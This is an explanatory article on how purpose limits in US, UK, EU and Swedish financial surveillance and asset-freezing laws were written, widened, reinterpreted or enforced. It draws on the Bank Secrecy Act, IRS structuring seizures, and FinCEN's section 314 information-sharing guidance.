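# Purpose limits in financial surveillance and asset-freezing laws, and how well they held

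## Purpose limits in financial law and how to judge whether one held

A purpose limit is a legal provision that confines a power, or the data collected under it, to stated ends. Such limits are common in financial laws that make banks pass customer information to the government and in those that let a government stop people from using their money. Both kinds of power can be used on people whom no court has convicted. Legislatures have often granted these powers in response to a particular danger, such as terrorism or a hostile state, and the purpose limit restricts the power to that danger. The United States, Britain, Canada and the European Union have all enacted purpose limits. Their experience is relevant to powers that are not yet settled, such as an emergency freeze on funds that an AI system controls.

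### Collecting data and freezing money

The main American law on collecting financial data is the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, which requires financial firms to keep records and report transactions to the government. The two most important reports are the currency transaction report (CTR) and the suspicious activity report (SAR). A bank files a CTR for cash transactions above $10,000, even if nothing seems suspicious. It files a SAR, which is confidential, when a transaction looks like a possible crime. Both go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the database. The BSA also aims to have firms run "reasonably designed risk-based programs" against money laundering and terrorist financing, so a bank's own staff look for signs of these crimes before any agency asks. A report gives the government information about a customer's money but does not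 by itself block it.

A freeze, or blocking, is an order that stops anyone from moving or using money or property, without changing who owns it. Often the government begins with a designation, which officially names a person or group as the target. Banks then check their customers and payments against the names and hold whatever matches. The main US law for freezing foreign-linked assets in a declared emergency is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter lets the President prohibit any dealing in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, including its use, transfer or withdrawal. Forfeiture, by contrast, permanently transfers property to the state. IEEPA allows the President to confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked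 by a foreign country or its nationals.

Banks carry out both kinds of order, but they are poorly placed to enforce purpose limits. Under IEEPA, a firm that complies with a freezing order is released to that extent from what it owed the customer, and no court may hold it liable for what it did in good faith. Wilful disobedience carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. A compliance officer who doubts that an order serves its stated purpose therefore has strong reason to carry it out. Checking the purpose is left to courts, legislatures, auditors and any customers who find out about the order.

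### Four ways to write the limit

Some acts open with a statement of purpose, which is the weakest form of purpose limit. In the BSA's, Congress declared that the act's reports should be "highly useful in" criminal, tax or regulatory investigations and in intelligence work against terrorism, among other things. A judge may consult this statement when interpreting the rest of the act, but the statement alone does not prohibit officials from using the reports for unlisted purposes.

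A ban on using a power for other ends is stronger, because it binds the official who holds the power. IEEPA's authorities are for dealing with a foreign threat over which the President has declared an emergency, and they "may not be exercised for any other purpose". How much such a ban excludes depends on how narrowly the permitted purpose is defined, and IEEPA's ban binds the President, who also declares the emergency.

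Other limits restrict what recipients may do with data after it is collected. Under the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP), the US Treasury searches payment messages obtained from SWIFT, the network that carries them between banks. "Data may be searched only for counter-terrorism purposes", according to the questions and answers in the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*. Such a restriction has to bind everyone who receives a copy, because it does not limit a later recipient who never accepted it.

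The last form is a closed list of recipients, which names the bodies that may receive the data and excludes all others. It has a practical advantage over the other forms because whether the tax office received a file is a question of fact, while an official's reason for opening it can be hard to prove. But the drafter has to say explicitly that the list is closed. The BSA's declaration refers to "information sharing among financial institutions, their agents and service providers", along with regulators, the Treasury and law enforcement, but that clause does not exclude bodies it leaves out. A closed list also does not control what a listed recipient does with the data, so a careful drafter would add a restriction on use.

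### Purpose limitation in data protection law

Outside finance, the same idea is a general principle of privacy law. In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, adopted guidelines containing the first internationally agreed privacy principles. OECD (2013) revised the guidelines but left the eight basic principles unchanged. One requires whoever collects personal data to specify the purpose no later than the time of collection. Later uses must serve that purpose or another that is "not incompatible" with it, and the collector must specify the new purpose each time it changes. Another principle forbids disclosing or using the data for anything else, except with the consent of the person concerned or by "the authority of law". Exceptions to the guidelines, including those for national security, should be as few as possible and known to the public.

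The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, made the principle binding law. Under Article 5(1)(b), organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not process it further in a manner incompatible with them. A new purpose can therefore differ from the original one if the two are compatible. Funta and Kohlenz (2026) accordingly describe the rule as a framework that permits a change of purpose under narrow conditions rather than a rigid prohibition.

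To judge whether two purposes clash, an organisation weighs several factors, which Luxembourg's data protection authority lists in CNPD's *Further processing of personal data*:

- the link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of collection, especially the relationship between the person and the organisation
- the nature of the data, with special attention to sensitive categories and criminal records
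- the possible consequences for the person
- the safeguards, such as encryption

For example, a bank holds payment records to run a customer's account. Checking those records for fraud against that customer would do well on most of these points, but selling them to landlords who want to vet tenants would do badly on nearly all of them.

No weighing is needed, however, if the person consents or if a law authorises the new use, provided the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect certain public objectives. Compulsory financial reporting rests on laws of this kind, so the general principle restrains a bank, or an official acting without a statute, far more than it restrains a legislature. A court can still ask whether the authorising law is proportionate. Otherwise, the protection has to come from the specific clause in the financial statute, and depends mostly on how that clause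 is worded.

Britain has gone far in settling the compatibility question in advance. It kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, and in 2025 Parliament added Article 8A to the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016). The article repeats the factors, then lists cases in which a new purpose counts as compatible regardless of them. Many of these cases are in an annex, which covers processing necessary to detect or prevent crime, protect public security, respond to an emergency, or assess and collect tax. The regulator's guidance, the ICO's *What are the annex 2 compatibility conditions?*, confirms that an organisation in one of these cases can skip the compatibility assessment, but must still show that the reuse is targeted and proportionate and that it could not reasonably achieve the same purpose by less intrusive means. A minister may add cases through regulations that Parliament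 must approve, but may remove only cases added by earlier regulations.

The EU is also revising its own text. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the European Union announced that the member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that the package would amend the GDPR and that the EU institutions still had to hold three-way negotiations (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

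### Function creep

Function creep is the gradual use of a power or dataset for purposes other than the one that justified it. Scholars used the phrase for years without defining it. To fill that gap, the law scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defined it in *The concept of function creep* (2021) as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

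Both halves of the definition are needed because systems acquire new uses all the time, and people usually call that innovation. In the working-paper version, Koops argued that function creep differs because it is a qualitative change that nobody has properly acknowledged as one, and which therefore escapes the debate it should have had. Each step looks like a small extension, but together the steps produce a different system. On this view, a complaint of function creep is a demand for the missing debate and does not prove that the new use is bad. A database built to catch drug money might be an excellent tool against people who swindle pensioners, but using it that way would still be function creep if nobody had openly decided to do so.

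Arif Kornweitz, a researcher on AI and humanitarian ethics, objects to treating repurposing as an exception when it is the normal course of things. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues that designers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, that it is often unclear which purposes count as incompatible, and that police and intelligence agencies have mandates broad enough to override purpose limits anyway. Much of this applies to financial data, which stays useful long after the original reason for collecting it has passed. But unlike an algorithm, a statute has a text and dated amendments, so even an observer who expects creep everywhere can find out when a use departed from the text and who approved the departure.

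### Four outcomes for a limit

Suppose a statute lets an agency hold bank records only for terrorism investigations, and the tax office asks for them. If the agency refuses, it has obeyed the limit. If the legislature adds tax to the permitted purposes, it has openly amended the limit. If the executive leaves the statute alone but decides that "terrorism investigations" covers any inquiry into money that might one day reach a terrorist, including tax inquiries, it has reinterpreted the limit. If the tax office gets the same records under another statute, or from a police force that already holds a copy, it has bypassed the limit.

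One clause can go through several of these outcomes. An agency may stretch a term for years before the legislature ratifies the practice, and a court may later strike down the stretched reading and restore the limit. Compliance does not by itself show that a limit held, because the clause may permit almost everything, or it may be narrow but officials may never have wanted to cross it. The best evidence comes from cases where officials had a reason to depart from the limit and did not.

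Open amendment narrows or ends the protection, so it is a failure for the person whose records the tax office now reads. It differs from reinterpretation or bypass because the question had to go back to the legislature that set the limit. Somebody had to propose new wording, opponents had a chance to object, and a majority had to vote for it. Voters know whom to blame, and a later legislature knows which words to repeal. After a reinterpretation or bypass, the old wording stays in the statute, and a citizen who reads it will believe in a protection that no longer exists. Reinterpretation and bypass fit Koops's description best.

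Openness is a matter of degree, though, and Sweden shows that function creep can happen through public legislation. Markus Naarttijärvi traces the changes in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). A 1973 act allowed preventive wiretaps on suspected members of terrorist organisations whom Sweden could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. In 1988, after the murder of Prime Minister Olof Palme, a parliamentary committee considered extending the measure to others and called further exceptions "out of the question". Yet when the government widened preventive surveillance in 2007, it cited the 1973 act to argue that the new powers were not unprecedented. Each step went through parliament and relied on the one before. An amendment is therefore fully open only if its sponsors admitted how much it changed.

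Naarttijärvi also separates creep from what he calls safeguard rollbacks, in which the purpose stays much the same but the checks weaken. In 2008 Sweden gave its signals intelligence agency access to cross-border cables and barred the police and the security service from directing the collection. In 2013 it allowed both bodies to direct collection. The government compensated by denying them intelligence on matters under criminal investigation, but in 2019 it dropped that restriction, leaving a rule against using the material within such investigations. A reader who checked only a law's stated purpose would miss such changes.

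### Why obedience is hard to see

Secrecy affects surveillance and freezing powers differently. A customer does not learn that a bank has filed a SAR, and so cannot complain if an official later reads it for the wrong reason. The evidence of that misuse is held inside the agency that committed it. The owner of a frozen account learns of the freeze as soon as a payment fails, but the reason can stay hidden. Under IEEPA, if a case reaches judicial review, the government may show classified evidence to the judge alone, so the owner may be unable to test whether the freeze served its declared purpose.

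An absence of known violations is therefore weak evidence that an agency obeyed the limit, unless someone outside the agency could have found violations. Search logs, audits and overseers with the power to stop a search all help, and the TFTP has all three. Without them, outsiders depend on court cases and leaks, which reveal some violations but don't show how many remain undetected.

Doubt about a limit can also do harm even when the limit holds. Kornweitz recounts how the World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data firm with ties to the intelligence sector. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. Red Crescent workers in Syria still feared for their safety, because the Assad government might suspect them of giving information to American agencies and they could not prove otherwise.

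## How Congress widened the stated purpose of US bank reporting, and once narrowed its use

The Bank Secrecy Act's declaration of purpose is section 5311 of title 31 of the U.S. Code. Congress wrote it in 1970 and amended it in 2001 and 2021 to widen the stated purpose. Over the same half-century, other laws, Treasury regulations and inflation greatly increased what banks report, mostly without any change to the declaration. In 2019, however, Congress restricted tax agents' use of the act's penalties to take money that people had earned lawfully.

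### Three versions of section 5311

The 1970 declaration stated its purpose in a single sentence, which was to require reports and records with a "high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings". The USA PATRIOT Act added another use when it became law on 26 October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 replaced the sentence with a list on 1 January 2021.

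| Version | Investigations and proceedings | Intelligence work | Other purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Criminal, tax or regulatory | None | None |
| 2001 | The same | Against "international terrorism" | None |
| 2021 | The same, plus "risk assessments" | Against "terrorism" | Preventing money laundering and terrorist financing; tracking criminal money; assessing risks that include tax evasion and fraud; sharing information |

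In 2001 Congress added "intelligence or counterintelligence activities, including analysis, to protect against international terrorism" to the act's stated purposes. The 1970 text already covered criminal investigations of terrorist acts such as bombings. But an intelligence analyst need not be working towards a charge or any proceeding in which the person concerned could see the evidence.

According to the notes in a pre-2021 edition of the U.S. Code's *Title 31*, that amendment applied to reports filed "on, before, or after" the day it became law. A report that a bank had filed in 1995, when the declaration mentioned only investigations and proceedings, was now also available to intelligence analysts. The notes also describe a review clause in the PATRIOT Act, under which the act's title on money laundering, including this amendment, would lapse if Congress passed a joint resolution after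 a set date in 2004. Congress repealed the clause in December 2004. This changed little, since Congress can always repeal a law by passing another, and the clause mainly offered a faster route to a vote.

The 2021 version, which is still the text in Title 31 of the U.S. Code, dropped the word "international", so the stated purpose now also covers intelligence work against purely domestic terrorism. Congress made this change by formal amendment, but the deletion of one adjective in a division of the annual defence bill is easy to miss. The new list also includes money laundering, which the declaration had not mentioned in its first fifty years.

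### Did the act spread beyond money laundering?

The BSA's declaration of purpose covered tax from the start, in 1970. Money laundering became a federal crime only in 1986, when Congress passed the Money Laundering Control Act, which punishes certain dealings with the proceeds of listed offences. These dates do not support the claim, often made by the BSA's critics, that it began as a law against money laundering and then spread to other things.

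Anthony (2026), a research fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, makes a more careful version of the complaint in testimony to a House subcommittee. He describes a history of "ever-moving goalposts," from tax evasion to drugs, then terrorism, and more recently fraud and immigration. This is a plausible account of what officials cared about in each decade, but a weaker account of the legal limit, because drug dealing and fraud were crimes in 1970 and the word "criminal" covered them.

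The breadth of the phrase "criminal investigations" is a better target for criticism, because it covers crimes that Congress had not yet created when it wrote the clause. Each new federal offence therefore widens the reports' purpose without any amendment to section 5311. Laundering itself was added to the act's purposes this way in 1986. An investigator can hardly breach a clause this broad, so compliance with it shows little.

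The 1986 act made it an offence to structure transactions, which means splitting them up to keep a bank from reporting them. Until then the reporting law had mainly put duties on banks, but ordinary depositors could now commit a crime by structuring their deposits. In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require suspicious activity reports, which can concern a possible violation of almost any law.

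*Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Treasury made minimal changes to the rules for currency transaction reports after it added suspicious activity reports. A 1994 law ordered exemptions for low-risk customers, but the large and regional banks GAO interviewed make little use of them because proving that a customer qualifies costs more and carries more legal risk than filing the report.

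### More filers, more reports, more users

Successive statutes and regulations extended reporting to new kinds of business. In fiscal year 2023, banks and credit unions filed about 84% of CTRs, casinos about 10%, and money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and money transmitters, about 4%.

The annual number of currency transaction reports (CTRs) rose 62%, from 12.9 million in fiscal year 2002 to 20.9 million in 2023. By 2025 there were about 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) a year, according to a letter to FinCEN from two chairmen on the House Financial Services Committee (2026).

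Each report also contains more information than it used to. When FinCEN made electronic filing compulsory in 2013, it added fields, including the customer's gender and an industry code, after police agencies said these would help their searches. The CTR form now has 57 fields. Some of the added fields are optional, but examiners expect banks to fill in whatever they know, so 77% of recent forms give the customer's gender. GAO estimated that about 60% of law enforcement agencies rarely or never use the gender field.

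In mid-2023, law enforcement agencies with direct access to the database numbered 327, of which 165 were federal and 162 were state or local. Nine federal agencies could also download the data into their own systems. Regulators and intelligence agencies have access as well. The declaration of purpose does not list permitted users, so Congress did not have to amend it as their number grew.

### A threshold that never moved

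Inflation may have caused much of the growth, without anyone deciding to expand reporting. The BSA set no reporting threshold for cash. The Treasury chose $10,000 in a 1972 regulation and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that an inflation-adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of CTRs by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Software has also increased the number by catching linked transactions that a teller would miss, while a shift to card payments has reduced it.

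Anthony traces the $10,000 threshold to a 1945 executive order. Adjusted for inflation since then, it would be about $180,000 today. He says the 1970 act wrote the figure into law, which conflicts with GAO's account. If GAO is right, the Treasury could have raised the threshold at any time in the past fifty years without asking Congress.

The rule covered smaller transactions in real terms each year, even though banks followed it exactly and nobody amended, reinterpreted or evaded it. This growth doesn't fit any of the usual ways in which a limit fails. It comes close to the imperceptible transformation in Koops's definition of function creep, but the change was in how many people the system covered rather than in what officials did with the data.

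Inflation may also have weakened the legal basis of the reporting rules. When the Supreme Court upheld them in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), it described them as covering "abnormally large" cash transactions. Justices Powell and Blackmun agreed with the result but warned that a significant extension of the rules would raise difficult constitutional questions. Anthony argues that inflation has already produced that extension. No court has since ruled that way, and an obvious objection is that the justices were writing about an extension of the regulations, whose dollar threshold has not changed.

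The 2020 act ordered the Treasury to review the reporting thresholds and report by January 2022. As of July 2024 it had not done so, and FinCEN officials blamed competing priorities. The *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), which a House committee approved in March 2026, would raise the CTR threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. It would also raise the main SAR threshold from $5,000 to $10,000 and order the Treasury to finish the overdue reviews. A Senate bill, the *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), would make the same increases. The American Bankers Association and 52 state associations support both bills, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025).

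The Treasury now seems willing to act on its own. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July 2026 that officials might raise the thresholds (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on increases that would take into account how long a bank had known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

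Near the Mexican border, however, FinCEN has lowered the threshold. It can issue a geographic targeting order, which imposes extra reporting on businesses in a named area. In 2025 it used one to require money services businesses in parts of Texas and California to report cash transactions of $200 or more. One small firm estimated that it would go from nine reports a week to 50,000. Courts in both states issued injunctions, and the Texas court called the order "unreasonable". FinCEN then reissued it with a $1,000 threshold and extended it to a larger area of 126 ZIP codes in three states. According to Anthony, Gacki could not say how many criminals the reports had caught when asked in Congress a few days later. FinCEN has kept using such orders. In September 2026 it was requiring certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more (Blankenship 2026, *FinCEN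 Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions*).

### Does anyone use the reports?

Banks filed more than 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Over that decade, law enforcement agencies opened or downloaded about 9 million of them, or 5.4%, through FinCEN's search portal. They accessed most of those only once. Even among reports from 2014, which had been available longest, agencies had accessed only 7.6% through the portal by 2023. GAO also combined the portal's records with those of agencies that keep their own copies of the reports, and found that agencies accessed about 4 million of the decade's reports in fiscal year 2023, or less than 3%.

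These figures are rough, with errors in both directions. An agent can download 5,000 reports in one session and read none of them, and the tax investigators' own system logs an access whenever it loads a page that happens to include a CTR. But an agent can also read a report's main details on the portal's results screen without opening it, which leaves no record. The 5.4% also excludes searches inside agencies' own systems. GAO did not study intelligence agencies, so there is no comparable figure for the use that Congress added in 2001.

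Anthony argues against the system with three numbers for a single year: $59 billion in compliance costs, 28.7 million reports of all kinds, and 275 investigations that began with them. The 275 includes only investigations that a report started, and only those by the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Most agencies search the database for people they already suspect. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of agencies used CTRs at least occasionally to develop leads in existing investigations, and 67% used them at least occasionally to spot new ones. Dividing all of the reports by one agency's new cases therefore makes the system look much less productive than it is.

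The House Financial Services Committee letter takes the same $59 billion figure from a consultancy's study of financial-crime compliance in general, which covers more than filing reports. FinCEN's estimates imply a cost of about $3.40 per CTR, while banks that disputed this told GAO it was between $10 and $81. At 21.5 million reports a year, the total would be between about $73 million and $1.7 billion. Even the higher total is a small part of $59 billion, so raising the CTR threshold would save banks much less than that figure suggests.

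Law enforcement agencies strongly defend the reports. An estimated 96% had used CTRs in the three years to January 2024, 91% called them important to their work, and 76% thought a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. Officials told GAO that criminals change their behaviour to avoid a CTR, which exposes them in other ways, particularly when a bank notices that they are splitting transactions and files a SAR. IRS investigators objected to GAO's suggestion that the threshold could rise without loss. Access records partly support their objection. Agencies are more likely to open a high-value report, but they open more reports for $20,000 or less because banks file so many of them.

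The same survey also supports the critics. An estimated 90% of agencies said they could have used SARs instead of CTRs, and 64% said they could have done so about as efficiently. The agencies that answered also get the reports free, and 40% of those surveyed did not respond. The defenders cannot point to results either. Only about 13% of agencies track their use of CTRs, and of the 23 that explained how, only two recorded anything about outcomes. The 2020 act required statistics on outcomes, and Anthony says the public is still waiting for them. The Justice Department has sent the Treasury an annual report since 2022, but GAO found no outcome measures for CTRs in the second one.

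Reports that are rarely used may still be useful as a group, because an investigator cannot know in advance which depositor will become a suspect. A searchable archive therefore has to hold many records that nobody will ever open. Privacy groups object to keeping files on millions of people who have done nothing suspicious in case one of them does later. Access statistics can't settle that disagreement, but they are relevant to the narrower test in section 5311, whether the reports are highly useful. GAO concluded that the CTR rules did not fully meet that test. Auditors can thus use a declaration of purpose as a standard even when it gives an individual customer little protection. However, GAO could only recommend changes. FinCEN agreed in 2024 to all four of its recommendations, including one to reduce the number of unused reports, but two years later the general threshold was still $10,000.

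### Seizing lawful money for structuring

The government also penalized depositors for evading the threshold. Suppose a shopkeeper takes in $19,800 in cash and deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Tuesday. Splitting the deposit to stop the bank from filing a CTR is a federal crime, punishable by a fine or prison, even if all the cash came from selling groceries. The government can also take the money.

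To prove structuring, the government must show that a person split the transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000, and meant to avoid the report. It does not have to show that the person knew structuring was illegal. The Supreme Court required proof of that knowledge in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), but Congress responded by deleting the word "willfully" from the statute. Many people could meet the three conditions without hiding any crime. Bankers told GAO that some customers break up a large deposit because they are uneasy about giving personal details, and the bank must then report them for structuring.

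Most seizures for structuring used civil forfeiture, a lawsuit against the property itself, which does not require criminal charges. A judge issues a seizure warrant on probable cause. To keep the money, the government must then show that a violation more likely than not occurred. In fiscal years 2012 to 2015, IRS Criminal Investigation seized $130.6 million this way in 649 investigations where structuring was the main ground. Many of these cases came from teams that search BSA reports for suspicious patterns.

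The agency's manual defined the programme's purpose as disrupting and dismantling criminal enterprises and depriving criminals of property from illegal activity. The statute contained no similar purpose limit. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) tested the agency's practice against the manual's purpose. The auditors drew a random sample of 306 investigations from the 431 in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 that involved civil seizures mainly for structuring. They dropped five that did not belong in the sample and another 23 for which they could not determine the source of the money, leaving 278.

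In 252 of the 278 cases, or 91%, the auditors found no evidence that the money came from an illegal source or was connected to any crime other than structuring. They called these legal-source cases. Cash-heavy businesses, such as restaurants and petrol stations, were involved in 210 of them. Investigators established tax violations in only 21 of the 252. In the other 231, the government had taken and kept $17.1 million.

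In nine out of ten sampled cases, the agency's files contained no evidence of another crime, though it had every opportunity to look for one. This does not prove that the money was clean, and the sample can't be used to judge cases in which structuring was a side issue in a drug or fraud investigation.

Agents relied mainly on the pattern of deposits. Of the 235 sets of seizure papers that the auditors could examine, 209 listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000. But 68 also listed transactions above $10,000, which someone trying to avoid reports would be unlikely to make. Agents used an interview with the owner before asking for the warrant in only six cases. They usually spoke to the owner after the seizure, often on the same day and before the owner knew about it, and used the answers to prove knowledge and intent. They advised the owner of the right to remain silent in five of the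 229 interviews on file.

Many owners had broken the law. In 141 of the interviews, the owner knew that large deposits required some kind of form and admitted to deliberately keeping deposits below the limit. Other owners, in 54 investigations, gave an ordinary explanation, such as an insurance policy that did not cover larger amounts of cash. In 43 of those investigations, the auditors found no sign that the agents had considered the explanation.

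The inspector general attributed the focus on lawful money to the "quick hit", in which agents identified a pattern, seized the account, negotiated a settlement and moved on to other work. Some federal prosecutors' offices encouraged this approach. A case against a grocer with a suspicious deposit history can be finished in weeks, whereas a drug organisation takes years to investigate. Owners had good reason to settle, since going to court would take time and money while the government held their working capital. In the 252 cases involving money from legal sources, only one owner took her case to a judgment, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

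The agencies also gained financially from forfeitures. State and local police who worked on a case could receive up to 80% of the proceeds, and they received $24.6 million of the $57.5 million forfeited from the civil seizures by September 2015. IRS Criminal Investigation drew $184.3 million from the Treasury's forfeiture fund over the same four years, although that covered forfeitures of every kind. The auditors did not show that these payments drove the choice of cases, but the payments gave agencies no more reason to pursue the criminal enterprises named in the manual than the grocers.

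The IRS restricted seizures for structuring before Congress changed the law. In October 2014 it announced that it would no longer seize money in cases based only on the structuring of legally obtained funds, unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. A *New York Times* article that month had brought the practice to wide attention. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. The number of IRS investigations with civil seizures for structuring had already dropped from 241 in fiscal year 2012 to 171 in 2014, and it fell to 22 in 2015.

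The IRS never accepted that it had done anything wrong. It told the auditors that structuring investigations "are not required to be tied to illegal source of funds", which was a correct reading of the statute. The auditors objected that the agency had departed from the purpose in its own manual. The inspector general wanted the IRS to return the $17.1 million. Instead, the IRS sent about 1,861 letters inviting people affected since October 2009 to petition for their money, and had received 454 petitions by the time of the audit. The auditors pointed out that people who had been through a seizure might not want to deal with the government again.

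### The limit Congress enacted in 2019

Section 1201 of the Taxpayer First Act, which became law on 1 July 2019, put the restriction into the statute. The IRS may make a civil seizure for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source, or if someone structured it to conceal a violation of some other criminal law or regulation. The agency must try in good faith to find everyone with an ownership interest and notify them within 30 days. An owner then has 30 days from the notice to ask for a court hearing. If the owner does, the IRS must return the money unless a judge hears both sides and finds, normally within 30 days of the request, probable cause for both the structuring and the link to another crime.

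This is a far stronger limit than the declaration in section 5311 because it specifies what officials must have evidence of and gives the person affected a quick way to enforce it. The hearing also corrects a fault in the old practice, in which judges approved seizures without hearing the owner's explanation.

The limit is narrow, however, because it applies to the IRS but not to the other federal agencies that can pursue structuring. Those agencies are bound only by the policies their departments choose to keep. In a joint task force, one of them could in principle ask for a warrant that the IRS could not. Congress also did not change the offence itself, so a prosecutor can still charge someone with structuring lawful money. The new test does not cover forfeiture after a criminal conviction.

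The act's separate effect is difficult to measure because IRS seizures had collapsed almost five years before it passed. If the number stayed low afterward, the agency might have been obeying the statute, or it might already have lost interest after bad publicity. The act clearly changed who could bring the practice back. The 2014 policy allowed exceptions, and a later head of the division could have withdrawn it, whereas lifting the statutory restriction would take another vote in Congress.

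## How a clause limited to money laundering and terrorism came to cover fraud and unauthorised work

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 added intelligence work to the Bank Secrecy Act's stated purposes and created two ways to share information about suspects. Section 314(a) lets investigators ask banks to search for named people, and section 314(b) lets banks share information with one another. Congress limited both to terrorism and money laundering and has not changed that wording since. But by the summer of 2026, FinCEN was telling banks that they could share suspicions of fraud under section 314(b), and was asking them to report signs that employers were paying people who had no permission to work.

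### Investigators ask and banks search

Investigators often know a suspect's name but not where that person banks. Section 314(a) lets them ask thousands of financial firms at once. FinCEN's regulation requires the investigating agency to certify in writing that it has credible evidence linking each person on its list to terrorist activity or money laundering. FinCEN posts the names on a secure website, normally every two weeks, and the firms have 14 days to search accounts from the past 12 months and transactions from the past six months. A bank that finds a match reports only that it has one, and the investigator needs a subpoena or a similar order to see the records.

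The statute also bars a bank from using the names "for any purpose other than identifying and reporting on activities" that may involve terrorism or money laundering. The certification must concern terrorism or laundering, but nothing in section 314 stops a prosecutor from using the subpoenaed records to prove some other crime.

At first only federal agencies could make these requests. In February 2010, after publishing a proposal for comment, FinCEN amended the regulation to let state and local police, foreign agencies and FinCEN itself make them too. A foreign agency qualifies if its country gives American investigators similar access. FinCEN made the change partly because a legal assistance treaty with the European Union obliged the United States to help European investigators trace accounts. It kept the certification, and in laundering cases it wanted assurance that the investigation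 was significant and that ordinary methods had failed. The permitted purpose stayed the same, but the agencies that could make requests grew from a few federal bodies to potentially thousands of police forces.

### Banks compare notes

Section 314(b) addresses cases in which no single bank knows enough to recognise a crime. One bank may see a large payment leave a customer's account, for example, while a second sees it arrive and go straight out again as cash. Banks that choose to register with FinCEN may share information with each other about people "suspected of possible terrorist or money laundering activities". FinCEN's regulation likewise covers activities that a firm "suspects may involve possible terrorist activity or money laundering". A bank that follows the rules gets a safe harbor, which protects it from liability for sharing the information and for not telling the customer.

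A bank that shares information for some other purpose loses the safe harbor, though the sharing is still legal if another law allows it. Federal privacy law lets banks disclose customer information to prevent fraud, but it gives them no comparable immunity from lawsuits. Unlike a freezing order, Section 314(b) therefore gives a compliance officer a reason to respect the purpose limit, because the bank will bear the cost if a court decides that the sharing fell outside it. For years, this led many banks to keep quiet about suspected fraud.

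The meaning of "money laundering" determined what they could share. FinCEN's regulation defines it as conduct that is an offence under section 1956 or 1957 of title 18. Both sections depend on a list of specified unlawful activities, the crimes whose proceeds a person can launder. The Congressional Research Service's *Money Laundering* divides section 1956 into four kinds of laundering, according to whether the person meant to promote a further crime, conceal the money's origin, avoid a reporting requirement or evade tax.

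Each time Congress adds a crime to the list, banks may share suspicions about its proceeds, even though the text of section 314 has not changed. In 2016, for example, Congress added certain wildlife trafficking offences. But the growth of the list only partly explains how the clause came to cover fraud, because mail fraud and wire fraud were already on it in 2001. The rest of the change came from FinCEN's successive interpretations of how closely a bank's suspicion must relate to the proceeds of a crime, rather than to the crime itself.

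### From the proceeds of fraud to suspected fraud

FinCEN's first answer was *Guidance on the Scope of Permissible Information Sharing Covered by Section 314(b)* (2009), which confirmed that banks could share information connected with a listed crime, including fraud, if they suspected that a transaction involved the proceeds. The sharing still had to be aimed at identifying and reporting possible laundering or terrorism.

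Three years later, a company owned by financial institutions asked whether it could run a paid database under section 314(b). Banks would pool their data, and the company would help them detect laundering or fraud. In its *Administrative Ruling Regarding the Participation of Associations of Financial Institutions* (2012), FinCEN agreed that the company could take part, but warned that the safe harbor did not cover sharing solely to identify fraud. The information had to relate to a transaction involving the proceeds of fraud. FinCEN said it was "unable to expand the coverage of its regulations beyond its statutory authority", and reminded the company that other disclosures could create duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

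FinCEN kept to the purpose limit in 2012 even though it had a reason to want more information sharing. Its director, Freis (2010), had told bankers in *Prepared Remarks of James H. Freis, Jr* that nobody pressed harder than FinCEN for attention to the link between fraud and money laundering, and had described that link as central to the agency's mission.

The limit weakened in stages. FinCEN's *Section 314(b) Fact Sheet* (2020) withdrew both earlier documents. A bank no longer needed specific information tying the activity to criminal proceeds, and the activity did not have to be a transaction. Attempts counted, as did efforts to recruit "money mules", people who let criminals move money through their accounts. The bank still needed a reasonable basis to believe that the activity might involve laundering or terrorism. FinCEN maintained that the new guidance followed the statutory text, and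 said it made the change to get better results from the programme.

On 12 June 2026 FinCEN replaced that fact sheet with one that names fraud directly. According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), a bank need not identify any proceeds, and "a suspicion of fraud is sufficient". The law firm notes that the new fact sheet does not address section 314(a), so investigators' requests still require the old certification.

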